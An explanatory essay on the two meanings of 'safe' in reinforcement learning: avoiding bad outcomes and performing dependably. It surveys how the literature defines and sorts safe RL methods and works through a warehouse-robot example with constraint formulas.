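# Two meanings of safety in reinforcement learning: avoiding bad outcomes and performing dependably

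## Reinforcement learning and the two things "safe" can mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Engineers have used it to steer robots, play board games, manage energy storage and train language models. "Safe reinforcement learning" covers cases where a mistake costs money or hurts someone, and researchers use the phrase for two different aims. Some want the system to avoid bad outcomes, such as a collision. Others want it to perform dependably, with results that do not drop sharply in bad conditions or after a software update. A system can meet one aim and fail the other, so anyone building or approving such a system needs to know which aim a promise of "safety" refers to.

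### Agents, rewards and returns

The program that learns is called the agent, and whatever it interacts with is its environment. For a robot that carries crates across a warehouse, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, at each time step: the robot's position, its battery charge and the obstacles nearby. The agent then picks an action, such as turning left or braking. The environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number the designers chose to indicate how well things are going. They might give 10 points for each crate delivered and nothing otherwise. The agent's rule for picking an action in each state is its policy, usually written π. Researchers call this arrangement a Markov decision process if the current state contains everything about the past that matters for what happens next.

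An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, such as one shift. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually discounted. Discounting multiplies each reward by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for every step before the agent receives it. With γ = 0.99, a delivery worth 10 points counts for about 9 if it is ten steps ahead and about 3.7 if it is a hundred steps ahead.

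Luck enters every shift. A pallet blocks an aisle, a wheel slips, and the same policy earns a different return. Standard reinforcement learning therefore looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the probability-weighted average over everything that can happen when the agent follows π.

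The same terms apply to language models. In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), the model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and the next token (a word or part of a word) is the action.

### Learning, deployment and where the danger falls

An agent starts without information about which actions lead to high reward, so it has to explore by taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A common method is to take the action currently estimated to be best 90% of the time and a random action the other 10%. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most exploration methods ignore how risky an action is, and that random exploration can lead to states that damage the agent or things around it. For example, a robot that starts with no outside knowledge has to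 hit a shelf to learn that doing so is bad, and it may need to hit it several times because a single bad result could be due to chance.

A standard classroom exercise shows how exploration changes what counts as dangerous. An agent must cross a grid along the edge of a cliff. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, which also sends it back to the start. An algorithm called Q-learning finds the shortest route, right along the edge, but keeps falling off because a tenth of its moves are random exploration. Another, Sarsa, takes those random moves into account when it values a route, and it learns a detour further from the edge. Once the random moves stop, the edge route is harmless and quicker than the detour.

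Learning and deployment (the period when the system is in use) therefore need separate safety claims. The cliff walker is in danger only while it learns. A warehouse robot trained in a simulator breaks nothing when it crashes during learning, but it is at risk in deployment, when it has to move on a real floor that is more slippery than the simulated one.

Safety also depends on how the agent gets its data. In online learning, it gathers experience by acting in the environment. In offline learning, it works from a fixed record of past behaviour, such as the logs of robots driven by human operators, and takes no actions of its own until deployment. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) presents offline learning as the alternative where interaction is too costly or dangerous. Offline learning removes the danger of exploration,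 but its characteristic failure, according to the glossary in *CoupVisor* (2026), is that the learned policy proposes actions the record never covered. If no operator ever reversed a loaded robot down a ramp, the logs don't show what happens next, and the policy may mistakenly rate the manoeuvre highly, with the error going unnoticed until the robot tries it.

### One word, two requirements

In reinforcement learning, "safe" can mean that the agent avoids bad outcomes, so that it never, or only rarely, reaches states or outcomes that someone has marked as unacceptable. It can also mean that the agent performs dependably, with a return that stays acceptable across episodes, conditions, policy updates or training runs.

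The simplest definition of safety as avoiding bad outcomes appears in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which credits it to Hans and colleagues. People label states "safe" or "unsafe", and an agent is safe if it never reaches an unsafe one. *SafeAdapt* (2026) calls a state safety-critical if at least one action available there is unsafe, and calls a policy safe if it picks a safe action in every safety-critical state. For the warehouse robot, the top of a stairwell is safety-critical because driving forward is one of the available actions. Neither definition takes return into account, so a robot that never leaves its charger satisfies both.

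Dependable performance concerns only the return. A robot that delivers forty crates every shift, in summer and winter and before and after each update, is dependable even if it cuts across a footpath full of people on every trip.

The literature conflates these requirements so often that Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call the term "safe RL" "heavily overloaded". They list consistent performance and maintaining safety constraints as separate aspects of it, while García and Fernández's definition joins reasonable performance and safety constraints with an "and/or". Galesloot and colleagues distinguish a guarantee of performance from a guarantee of safety. Their example is safe policy improvement, a family of methods which guarantee that, with high probability, a new policy performs at most a set margin worse than the current one. These methods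 assume that the current policy is safe, so someone who approved a delivery robot because of the name would have a guarantee about its deliveries but not about collisions.

### Four questions about dependable performance

"Dependable" is still too vague to test, because it can mean that the return is steady between episodes, under changed conditions, after a policy update, or across repeated training runs. Evidence for one of these is little evidence for the others.

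When the same policy runs repeatedly in the same warehouse, its returns vary only by chance. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measure this variation by running a fixed policy many times. They record both how widely the returns spread and how bad the worst ones are, because two policies with the same spread in the middle of their returns can have very different worst returns. They apply the same two measures within a single training run and across several runs. On simulated control tasks and 60 Atari games, the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

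An agent can perform steadily in the setting it knows and still fail every time in a slightly different one. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, test this on agents built from language models. They rerun the same tasks with reordered data fields, rephrased instructions or tools that time out, and divide the new success rate by the old one. They score this robustness (a similar success rate under such changes) separately from consistency (the same result on repeated attempts) and safety (limited harm when the agent fails). Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

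If a machine keeps learning while it works, in a warehouse for example, an update to its policy can suddenly worsen its performance on the job. Training changes a policy in small steps, each based on a small random sample of experience. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) took trained policies for simulated walking machines, applied many alternative updates to each, and recorded the return after every update. On a two-legged walker trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, the standard deviation of those returns was about 799 points. A modified algorithm reduced it to 196. On another simulated runner, the same modification increased it from 265 to 413, so how much an update can hurt performance depends on the combination of algorithm and task.

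The last question is whether the same training recipe would produce an equally good policy if someone ran it again. Researchers usually check this by changing the random seed, the number that fixes all of a program's random choices. On a hover task in a robot simulator, *GzDRL* (2026) reports that five runs with the same seed gave identical returns of 18.43, while five with different seeds averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three training runs of a 35-billion-parameter model varied little, with final success rates of 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%, but all three started from the same partly trained model, which probably left them less room to differ.

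Jabs and colleagues note that agents often reach the same return while acting very differently. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a measure of one aspect of a model's behaviour was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in three runs with the same reward, so even its sign depended on the seed. Variation between runs matters little to a buyer who tests one trained policy and then freezes it, but it matters a great deal to a company that retrains its robots every month. This month's robot could take corners closer to people than last month's did and still earn the same return.

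### Why maximising expected return secures neither

A policy with a high average return can still cause rare disasters. Suppose the warehouse robot can take a short route that earns 100 points a shift but, once in a thousand shifts, ends in a collision and a return of −5,000. A longer route earns 90 points every time. The short route averages 94.9 points, so an agent that maximises expected return takes it. A fleet that works a thousand shifts a week would then have about one collision a week, with every robot working as designed. The agent would take the long route only if the designers set the return after a collision below −9,900, and few people could say whether −5,000 or −10,000 is the right figure.

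García and Fernández reproduce an example from Heger (1994) that shows the same trade-off. One policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but a worst possible return of 44 + 2γ. Another has an expected return of 310 + 2γ and never earns less than that. The standard criterion selects the first policy because its expected return is one point higher. García and Fernández call this criterion "risk-neutral" because it depends only on the mean of the return distribution. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average score because of the same problem. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still look fine on average.

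Considering the spread and the worst cases as well as the average solves part of this problem, but only if the reward records the harm, and often it does not. If the designers reward the robot only for crates, a near miss with a worker does not change the return. The mean, the spread and the worst shift can all look excellent while the robot brushes past people every few minutes. No statistic computed from the return can reveal harm that the reward leaves out, so many methods track harm in a separate signal, called the cost, and set a limit on it. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez argue more generally that an agent whose objective differs from what people really want cannot be safe, however good its algorithm.

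Rewards that penalise harm can do a good deal to prevent it. In the helicopter task of a 2009 reinforcement learning competition, a crash carried a very large negative reward, and García and Fernández observe that the winner must also have kept crashes down because it earned the highest total. This worked because the organisers had foreseen the harm, could detect it, and had made the penalty large enough to outweigh anything a reckless flight might gain.

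### What "stable" means to a control engineer

"Stable" also has several meanings. Chan and colleagues use "stability" for steady performance within a training run, and Jabs and colleagues use it for a narrow spread of returns after an update. The term is older in control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats. There, a stable system returns to a resting state after a disturbance, as a two-wheeled robot swings back upright after a shove.

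Stability in the engineer's sense is worth having, but it describes how a robot moves, not how steady its returns are. The two-wheeled robot may right itself every time and still deliver forty crates on one shift and twelve on the next. A robot that circles the warehouse all day has no resting state to settle into, yet its returns may hardly vary. Stability doesn't prevent bad outcomes either, because a robot can hit someone as it swings back upright.

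## How surveys define and sort safe reinforcement learning

Most later surveys of safe reinforcement learning start from García and Fernández's 2015 survey. Its definition of "safe" covers both avoiding bad outcomes and performing dependably, but its categories of methods don't separate the two. A reader may therefore know a method's category without knowing which kind of safety the method is meant to provide.

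### A definition with two "and/or"s

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important "to ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints" during learning and/or deployment. Each "and/or" allows three readings, so the definition covers nine different requirements. A warehouse robot that never drives off the stairs once deployed fits the definition, even if it fell off them every day in training. So does a robot that delivers a steady number of crates from its first day of learning but keeps bumping into people.

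The definition's loose wording suited a survey because it let García and Fernández include methods that other researchers had not designed for dangerous tasks, such as starting an agent off with human demonstrations, which also reduces accidents. The definition would be useless as a requirement because it doesn't quantify "reasonable" or specify who chooses the constraints and how often the agent may break them.

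### Sorting by the part of the algorithm that changes

The scheme's two main branches are methods that change the optimisation criterion, meaning the quantity the agent tries to maximise, and methods that change only how the agent explores.

The criterion branch has four groups. Under a worst-case criterion, the agent maximises its lowest return instead of its average. The low return may come from bad luck or from an error in the agent's model of its environment. A risk-sensitive criterion trades return against risk, and a parameter sets how cautious the agent is. Some versions pass the return through an exponential function, which penalises variable returns, and others subtract a weighted measure of risk from the expected return. Under a constrained criterion, the agent maximises expected return using only policies that stay within stated limits. The last group contains other criteria, mostly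 from finance, such as the Sharpe ratio, which compares the average return with its spread.

The exploration branch has two groups. In the first, the agent uses outside knowledge, which can be initial information about the task, a set of demonstrations from which it derives a policy, or advice from a teacher during learning. The teacher can be a person or a simple controller, and need not be an expert. In the second group, risk-directed exploration, the agent estimates the risk of each action as it learns and uses that estimate to help choose its actions.

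Neither main branch corresponds to a meaning of safety. Sorting the groups by what they protect gives a different picture:

| Group in the taxonomy | What the designers change | Which kind of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case criterion | The agent maximises its lowest return, over chance events or over possible models | Dependable performance |
| Risk-sensitive criterion, exponential function | Variable returns count for less | Dependable performance |
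| Risk-sensitive criterion, weighted sum | The agent maximises expected return minus a risk term | Both: the risk term can be the variance of the return or the probability of reaching an error state |
| Constrained criterion | Only policies within stated limits qualify | Both: floors on return and caps on its variance, but also limits on visiting states the agent cannot recover from |
| Other criteria | Measures from finance replace the expected return | Dependable performance |
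| Outside knowledge: initial information and demonstrations | The agent starts from examples instead of random actions | Avoiding bad outcomes, mainly during learning |
| Outside knowledge: teacher advice | A teacher supplies actions or information | Both: some teachers step in at a dangerous state, others after a low return |
| Risk-directed exploration | A risk estimate steers the choice of actions | Both: the estimate measures unpredictability, and designers use it to prevent crashes |

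The clearest case is the weighted sum, whose objective is the expected return minus β times a risk term, where β sets the degree of caution. Sato and colleagues used the variance of the return as the risk term, and Geibel and Wysotzki used the probability of ending up in an error state. The two methods share a formula and a category in the taxonomy, but the first would make a robot's return vary less from shift to shift, while the second would help it avoid the stairs.

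The four constrained methods in the survey's overview are just as mixed. One requires a minimum expected return, and another limits the variance. Moldovan and Abbeel's method lets the agent visit only states from which it can return to its starting point with a probability the user sets. This is meant to avoid irreversible failures, such as crashing a helicopter. Abe and colleagues' method, which they deployed at New York State's tax department to plan debt collection, had to respect legal, business and resource limits, though few people would call a resource limit a safety requirement.

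García and Fernández acknowledge that some of the boundaries are matters of convention. They write that the constrained criterion could have gone in the exploration branch, because the agent still maximises expected return. They also discuss Gehring and Precup's "controllability", a measure of how predictable an action's results are, which belongs to risk-directed exploration because the agent uses it as a bonus when choosing what to try. If Gehring and Precup had written it as a constraint, it would belong to the constrained group, even though the idea of danger would be the same. García and Fernández find more than a dozen notions of risk across the 30 methods in the overview, including error states, unfamiliar states and a human teacher's own judgement. They conclude that most of these methods have different safety objectives and therefore produce different "safe" policies.

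A small example that they reproduce from Geibel and Wysotzki shows that a policy can have steady returns and still be unsafe. An agent moves around a grid that contains error states and two goals, one right beside an error state and the other in a safer area. Reaching a goal earns 1 point and everything else earns 0. Entering an error state ends the run but carries no penalty, and 21% of moves go in the wrong direction. If every run ends at a goal or an error state, the undiscounted return is either 1 or 0, and its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of reaching a goal. A policy that reaches a goal 95% of the time therefore has the same variance, 0.0475, as one that reaches a goal only 5% of the time. A policy that always ended in an error state would have a variance of zero, the lowest possible. The worst return doesn't distinguish these policies either, because it is 0 for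 every policy. The expected return does, but with discounting it can favour a quick route past an error state over a slower and safer one.

### Finding the meaning behind the word

The most reliable way to tell which meaning of safety a paper uses is to check which quantity its guarantee limits. A threshold on costs, visits to unsafe states or forbidden actions suggests that safety means avoiding bad outcomes. A threshold on the average return, its spread, its worst value or its gap to a baseline policy suggests that safety means dependable performance. Readers can check this in the method's formulas even when the title and abstract are vague.

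The distinction between avoiding bad outcomes and performing dependably needs some care when an author defines danger through the reward. Hans and colleagues label states so that an agent can avoid dangerous ones, but according to García and Fernández, a transition counts as fatal in that work when its reward falls below a threshold. The agent therefore avoids only the harms that the reward reflects. A cost, on the other hand, may measure something harmless. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez illustrate a constraint with an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station. Keeping within this limit doesn't show that the car would avoid hitting pedestrians.

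*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods for constraints that must hold at every step, and sorts them by when the protection starts. Some methods produce a safe policy only after training has converged and the policy has settled, while others also keep every intermediate policy safe. In one example, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. A method of the first type may break many glasses during training and still count as safe.

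### How later surveys divide the field

Some authors map the two meanings onto the 2015 taxonomy. Simão's doctoral thesis, *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), describes changed criteria as a way to ensure reasonable performance and changed exploration as a way to prevent undesirable outcomes. This is about half right, because most of the exploration methods do try to prevent accidents, but so does some of the work in the criterion branch, such as Geibel and Wysotzki's on error states and Moldovan and Abbeel's on a recoverable helicopter.

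The thesis doesn't fit that division. Simão studies safe policy improvement and constrained reinforcement learning, which seeks a policy that satisfies safety constraints. A diagram of the thesis's scope puts both problems under changed criteria and also links constrained learning to safe exploration. The section headings separate the two problems better, with policy improvement under "reliability" and constrained learning under "safety constraints", although the title applies "safe" to both.

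Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez first sort safe reinforcement learning by what safety means. They list consistent performance, keeping to constraints, and two aspects that the 2015 definition leaves out: the agent's objective must match what people really want, and people must be able to intervene, for example with an emergency stop. They consider a stop button mandatory in any real application, though not enough by itself to make an agent safe. They then label earlier definitions with the aspects each one covers. They mark only García and Fernández's definition for consistent performance. They place the others under constraints or intervention, except for the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning about machines with the wrong purpose, which they place under either the objective or intervention.

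After breaking the term into parts, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez offer their own definition, which repeats García and Fernández's wording and adds that the system must have the right objective and a mechanism for human intervention. Both additions are required, but the definition keeps the original "and/or" between performance and constraints. A robot that makes deliveries reliably and has a well-chosen reward and a stop button could therefore satisfy the definition without respecting any safety constraints.

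*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a wider range of meanings, listing five definitions of safety. Two, from a dictionary and an encyclopedia, concern protection from harm. A third is based on labelling states, and a fourth calls agents safe if they "act, reason, and generalize obeying human desires". The last, from Moldovan and Abbeel, requires that the agent can reach each state it visits from any other, so that its errors are reversible. None of the five mentions steady returns, and they also conflict with one another. A robot that knocks someone over and drives on can meet Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement, because the error is reversible for the robot, but it fails the dictionary's. The review then models safe reinforcement learning as a constrained Markov decision process, which means maximising return while keeping expected costs under set limits. This model covers obedience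 to human desires only if someone can express it as a cost.

Researchers who work on policy improvement start from a different list. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) call safety "an overloaded term" that can refer to the inherent uncertainty of the environment, safe exploration, or parameter uncertainty, which here means not knowing the environment's true transition probabilities. They choose the last meaning and define "safe" relative to a baseline, such as a conventional controller. This suits their setting, industrial control of machines like gas turbines, where engineers often have only recorded data to learn from. They cite García and Fernández for the list but leave out limits on harm, although García and Fernández include a group of constrained methods.

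*Safe reinforcement learning*, by Wang, Wang and Cheng, still sorts methods by algorithm. It divides them into those that modify the learning process, those that modify the learning objective, and offline learning. The first two categories are García and Fernández's branches under new names. The offline category specifies where the data comes from but does not define safety.

### Constraint keeping as the default meaning

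In surveys written since 2023, "safe" usually means that the agent satisfies constraints. Zhao and colleagues use "safety" and "constraint satisfaction" interchangeably. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, who cover both meanings of safety, observe that the constrained criterion is more common in recent work.

The constrained group has itself narrowed. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call safe reinforcement learning a broad concept and cite García and Fernández's four kinds of criteria, but cover only the constrained kind. They compare seven ways of writing a constraint, all of which limit either a cost signal or visits to unsafe states. The seven differ, for example, in whether the limit applies to an average over the episode or to every step. Caps on the variance of the return, one of García and Fernández's main examples of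 a constraint, appear only in a short passage on formulations outside the framework. Wachi and colleagues describe them as particularly useful in finance. In 2015, "constrained" could easily have meant a constraint on returns, but in recent surveys it nearly always refers to costs or unsafe states.

The definitions have shifted in the same way. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define the goal as maximising performance while satisfying safety constraints during training and deployment. Their definition omits the 2015 definition's "reasonable system performance" and replaces its second "and/or" with "and", so the constraints apply in both phases. They place worst-case and risk-sensitive criteria in the field's early history and call the constrained approach its "prevalent formalism". They treat robust reinforcement learning,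 which deals with uncertainty about the environment, as a related area that addresses a different problem. Their definition is stricter than much of the work it covers, since most agents designed for the constrained setting guarantee safety only after the learning phase, as Simão points out.

Control engineers take a similar position. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, describe safe reinforcement learning as a class of constrained problems in which violating a constraint leads to partial or complete system failure. They define a system as safe if it starts in a permitted state and never enters an unsafe one. A barrier function marks the edge of the safe region and is used to prove that the system stays inside it. A Lyapunov function is a quantity, similar to energy, whose steady decrease proves that the system settles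 down. The review's notion of safety therefore includes stability in the control engineer's sense, but not steady returns. Kushwaha and Biron compare their review with seven earlier ones on nine points, including the use of barrier functions, the coverage of constrained Markov decision processes and the range of applications. None of the nine points concerns the spread of returns, the worst return or performance relative to a baseline.

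Work from 2026 continues in this direction. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods For Nonstationary Environments*, surveys agents that keep learning while their surroundings change. The survey sorts methods by their mechanism for safe learning and catalogues how researchers formulate safety constraints, although steady performance under changing conditions would be a natural definition of safety in this setting. Bista's (2026) textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, includes "safety constraints and action filtering" among its recurring themes. In the preface, Bista also asks how a system can "remain reliable under uncertainty and constraints", a phrase that could cover both meanings.

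Surveys are an imperfect guide to what researchers do because their scope determines which methods they include. A survey of constraints, for example, can't show how common other approaches are. Many researchers who work on dependable returns call their work robust, risk-sensitive or offline reinforcement learning, so surveys of "safe" methods miss it. Safe policy improvement is the main exception because its name includes "safe". A reader of a recent paper can reasonably assume that "safe" refers to constraints unless "baseline" or "policy improvement" appears nearby.

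### One label or several

The best argument for a single label is that the same tools help both to avoid bad outcomes and to perform dependably. A Lagrange multiplier, which turns a limit into an adjustable penalty, handles a minimum return in work that García and Fernández survey and a maximum cost in the methods that Kushwaha and colleagues describe. Caution in unfamiliar situations also serves both purposes. Several of the algorithms that Scholl and colleagues compare stay close to the baseline policy wherever the data contain few examples of an action, which protects the return. In one of García and Fernández's own algorithms, the agent hands control to a teacher when it meets a state far from all known states, which prevents crashes.

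Real applications also tend to need both kinds of safety at once. Simão gives the example of an autonomous car that speeds to minimise travel time and so endangers its passengers. The same car could drive so slowly that it delivers them late. Because the two requirements share a label, textbooks and checklists cover them together. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez define both and provide such a checklist for practitioners.

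The argument for separate names is that people misread guarantees, and "provably safe" is easy to misread. *SafeAdapt* presents a method for "provably safe policy updates", which looks for a region of parameter settings in which every policy still avoids unsafe actions, provided the agent always takes the action it rates highest. Scholl and colleagues also call an algorithm provably safe, but their proof limits how far the new policy's expected return can fall below the baseline's. If a warehouse manager updated robots with the first method, they would still stop at the stairwell but might deliver half as many crates. With the second, deliveries would very probably hold up, but the proof would not cover the stairwell unless a fall reduced the return.

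Comparisons between methods are also easy to misread. Scholl and colleagues conclude that algorithms which restrict the set of allowed policies are "safer" than algorithms which penalise uncertain actions, because the former more consistently produce good policies. This ranking is about returns, but someone who wants fewer collisions could easily mistake it for evidence about them. García and Fernández raised a related problem in 2015 when they noted that the variety of risks made it difficult to create a common benchmark.

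The argument from shared tools is sound, but it supports only a common name for the field. A lower bound on return and an upper bound on collisions are different guarantees, even if the same algorithm enforces both. Separate names for the guarantees would help, but the obvious candidates, "robust" and "reliable", each have several meanings. Stating the bounded quantity in full is clearer. "Provably safe" could mean either "with 95% probability, the new policy's expected return is at most 2% below the current policy's" or "in service, the robot never drives forward at the top of the stairwell".

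## Deciding which meaning a problem calls for and writing it down

A team can deploy a different policy depending on whether its requirement is about collisions or returns, so it has to choose the requirement before it chooses an algorithm. A small example shows how much the results can differ.

### Four policies for one robot

Suppose a team has trained four policies for the same delivery robot and must choose one to deploy. A staff walkway runs through the warehouse, and the site rules forbid the robot from crossing it. The reward counts only deliveries, so a crossing doesn't change the return.

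| Policy | Return in an episode | Expected return | Lowest return | Episodes with a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 10 | 10 | 10 | All |
| B | 0 or 20, equally likely | 10 | 0 | None |
| C | Always 9 | 9 | 9 | None |
| D | 0 or 24, equally likely | 12 | 0 | Half |

A team that looks only at expected return deploys D. Its robot delivers nothing on half its shifts and crosses the walkway on half of them.

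If the team first rejects every policy that ever crosses the walkway, B and C remain, and the team chooses B for its higher expected return. People on the walkway are safe, but half of the shifts end without a delivery. If the team instead requires a return of at least 9 in every episode, A and C remain, and the team chooses A because it has the higher return. The robot then performs with perfect regularity but crosses the walkway on every shift.

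Only C satisfies both rules. It has the lowest expected return of the four, so a team that applies one rule and then picks the option with the highest expected return will never choose it. Applying both rules lowers expected return by 3 points compared with D, and a team that needs only one of them has no reason to accept that loss.

### Questions that settle the choice

A good first question is whether the damage is reversible. A carpenter can mend a scraped shelf, so a limit on the average number of scrapes makes sense. Episodes without injury don't make up for a worker's crushed foot, so that harm calls for a rule about bad outcomes, preferably one that applies to every episode. Reversibility works less well as a definition of safety. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that a ban on irreversible actions rules out good ones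 as well as bad. Under such a ban, for example, a packing robot could never seal a box.

The team should also check whether the reward reflects the harm. One way is to look at the return of a logged episode that everyone agrees was bad. If the robot crossed the walkway and still scored 10, no requirement on returns will rule out that behavior. In other applications, the low return is itself the harm. Simão mentions policies with some chance of a return low enough to bankrupt a company. A requirement for dependable performance addresses that danger directly.

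A rule about bad outcomes also requires someone to specify those outcomes in advance. A map can show the edges of a walkway but not the places where the robot might startle a visitor. Simão considers it infeasible to ensure safety during exploration without some prior knowledge, such as a set of safe states or a safe initial policy. One algorithm in the thesis needs an expert to supply a small model of the parts of the environment that matter for safety. Simão thinks this is reasonable because anyone deploying such a system should already understand those parts.

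When nobody can list the bad states, a program can still learn a cost function from people's judgements of examples. Ray and colleagues conjecture that learned costs will carry over between tasks better than learned rewards. For example, a cost for hitting a person would apply to whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product would help little with assembling another.

If a policy that people trust is already running, the easiest performance requirement is that a new policy match or exceed its expected return, because nobody has to decide what return is good enough. But the usefulness of this requirement depends on the baseline. If A is the policy in use, then B and D both meet the requirement, while C, the only policy that satisfies both rules, falls one point short.

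Finally, the team has to decide whether harm during learning counts. It doesn't if the robot learns in a simulator, but on a real floor the robot must meet the requirement from the first episode. This decision also affects how to write the limit. Wachi and colleagues observe that algorithms that reach the required safety only after training usually limit the total cost of an episode, while those that guarantee it throughout training typically limit the cost at every step.

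The warehouse may need both kinds of safety. A collision on the walkway could injure someone permanently, the reward doesn't account for crossings, and the walkway is on the map, so the team needs a rule against crossing it. If customers expect crates every day, the team also needs to set a minimum return.

### Formulas for a limit on harm

To write the rule against crossing, the team first defines a cost. Let cₜ be 1 if the robot is on the walkway at step t and 0 otherwise, and let T be the last step of the episode. The most common requirement limits the expected total cost:

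E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

This is the limit in a constrained Markov decision process, and d is a number the designers choose. If they ignore discounting, set d = 0.5 and assume each crossing lasts one step, Policy D exactly meets the limit. It also has the highest expected return, so the team ends up with Policy D again.

Discounting weakens the limit further, because a crossing late in the episode adds less to the total than an equally dangerous one at the start. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this in practice by averaging the cost over all recorded steps with equal weight.

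A designer who cares about how many episodes go wrong can limit the probability that the total cost reaches some level C:

P( c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T ≥ C ) ≤ p

With C = 1, this limits the share of episodes in which the robot crosses at all. D's share is 0.5, so any p below 0.5 excludes it. Setting p = 0 means the robot must never cross or, in mathematical terms, must "almost surely" not cross. Designers can also limit the average cost over the worst share of episodes, which is CVaR applied to cost instead of return.

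Some limits have to hold at every step:

cₜ ≤ w for every t

This form suits quantities such as speed or force, where w might be 1.5 metres per second. The limit can change over time, as a speed limit does along a road. According to Zhao and colleagues, many critical constraints in real applications take this form. Whether a car is about to hit something depends on its current state, not on how carefully it drove earlier. A looser version limits the expected cost at each step, E[cₜ] ≤ wₜ, which allows occasional breaches as long as the average over many episodes stays within the limit.

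The robot that never leaves its charger satisfies all these limits too. For tasks with a clear end, a designer can exclude it by requiring the robot to reach a goal without entering an unsafe state on the way. If G is the set of goal states and U the set of unsafe ones, the requirement is:

P( s_k is in G for some k ≤ T, and sₜ is not in U for any t ≤ k ) ≥ p

Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements like "avoid U until you reach G". Wachi and colleagues note that temporal logic helps designers put human knowledge into the system, and that it is the basis for shields, which remove unsafe actions before the agent can take them. The formula doesn't restrict what the robot does after it reaches the goal, and unless T is small, it allows the robot to take a long time to get there.

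Requirements for dependable performance have much the same form, but they use the return instead of the cost. The warehouse's floor is P(return ≥ 9) = 1. Designers can also set a floor on the CVaR of the return or on the worst-case return.

### Limits per step and limits per episode

A small risk at each step can add up to a large risk over an episode. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of entering the walkway at each of 100 steps, and the steps are independent. The chance of an episode without a violation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of episodes contain at least one. For only 1% of episodes to contain a violation, the risk per step has to be about 0.01%.

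The share of episodes that contain a violation depends heavily on whether violations at different steps are independent. If a sensor fails in one episode out of a hundred and the robot then spends all 100 steps of that episode on the walkway, the risk per step is still 1%, but only 1% of episodes contain a violation. If the robot instead crosses the walkway in one randomly chosen step of every episode, the risk per step is also 1%, but every episode contains a violation.

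The expected number of violations is one per episode in all three cases, so limits on the expected total or on the risk per step cannot distinguish them. The site manager would respond very differently to each, for example by replacing the faulty sensor but giving a different policy to the robot that crosses every time.

A designer who doesn't know how the risks at different steps depend on each other can still calculate an upper bound. By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one violation is at most the sum of the probabilities at the individual steps. A hundred steps at 0.01% each therefore give at most a 1% chance of a violation per episode. At 1% per step, the bound is 100%, so it provides no information.

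### Which limits convert into which

Wachi and colleagues also worked out how their seven ways of writing a constraint relate to one another. They say one way can be transformed into another if, for every constraint written the first way, some constraint written the second way allows exactly the same policies.

| What the designer limits | Formula | Relation to the other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected visits to unsafe states | E[discounted number of visits to U] ≤ d | Converts into a limit on expected total cost |
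| Expected total cost | E[discounted total cost] ≤ d | Converts into a limit on expected cost at each step |
| Expected cost at each step | E[cₜ] ≤ wₜ for every t | Covers both limits above |
| Probability of any unsafe state in an episode | P(some sₜ is in U) ≤ p | A limit on expected visits is a stricter substitute |
| Total cost in every episode | P(discounted total cost ≤ d) = 1 | Converts into a changing limit at every step |
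| Cost at every step, fixed limit | P(cₜ ≤ w) = 1 for every t | Special case of a changing limit |
| Cost at every step, changing limit | P(cₜ ≤ wₜ) = 1 for every t | Covers the two limits above |

In the simplest conversion, the designer assigns a cost of 1 to each step in an unsafe state and 0 to every other step. Converting a limit on the total into a limit on each step requires keeping track of how much of the total remains. Suppose the site rules allowed the robot 60 seconds on the walkway per shift. After it has spent 45 seconds there, 15 remain. The total stays within 60 exactly when no step uses more than the time remaining. The proof requires costs that are never negative, because otherwise the robot could exceed the limit early and later negative costs could bring the total back within it.

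When a budget is converted into a limit at each step, that limit depends on how much of the budget the robot has already used. Nobody can write it down beforehand as a fixed number, so the agent has to keep track of it. A site rule such as "never faster than 1.5 metres per second" is much easier to check.

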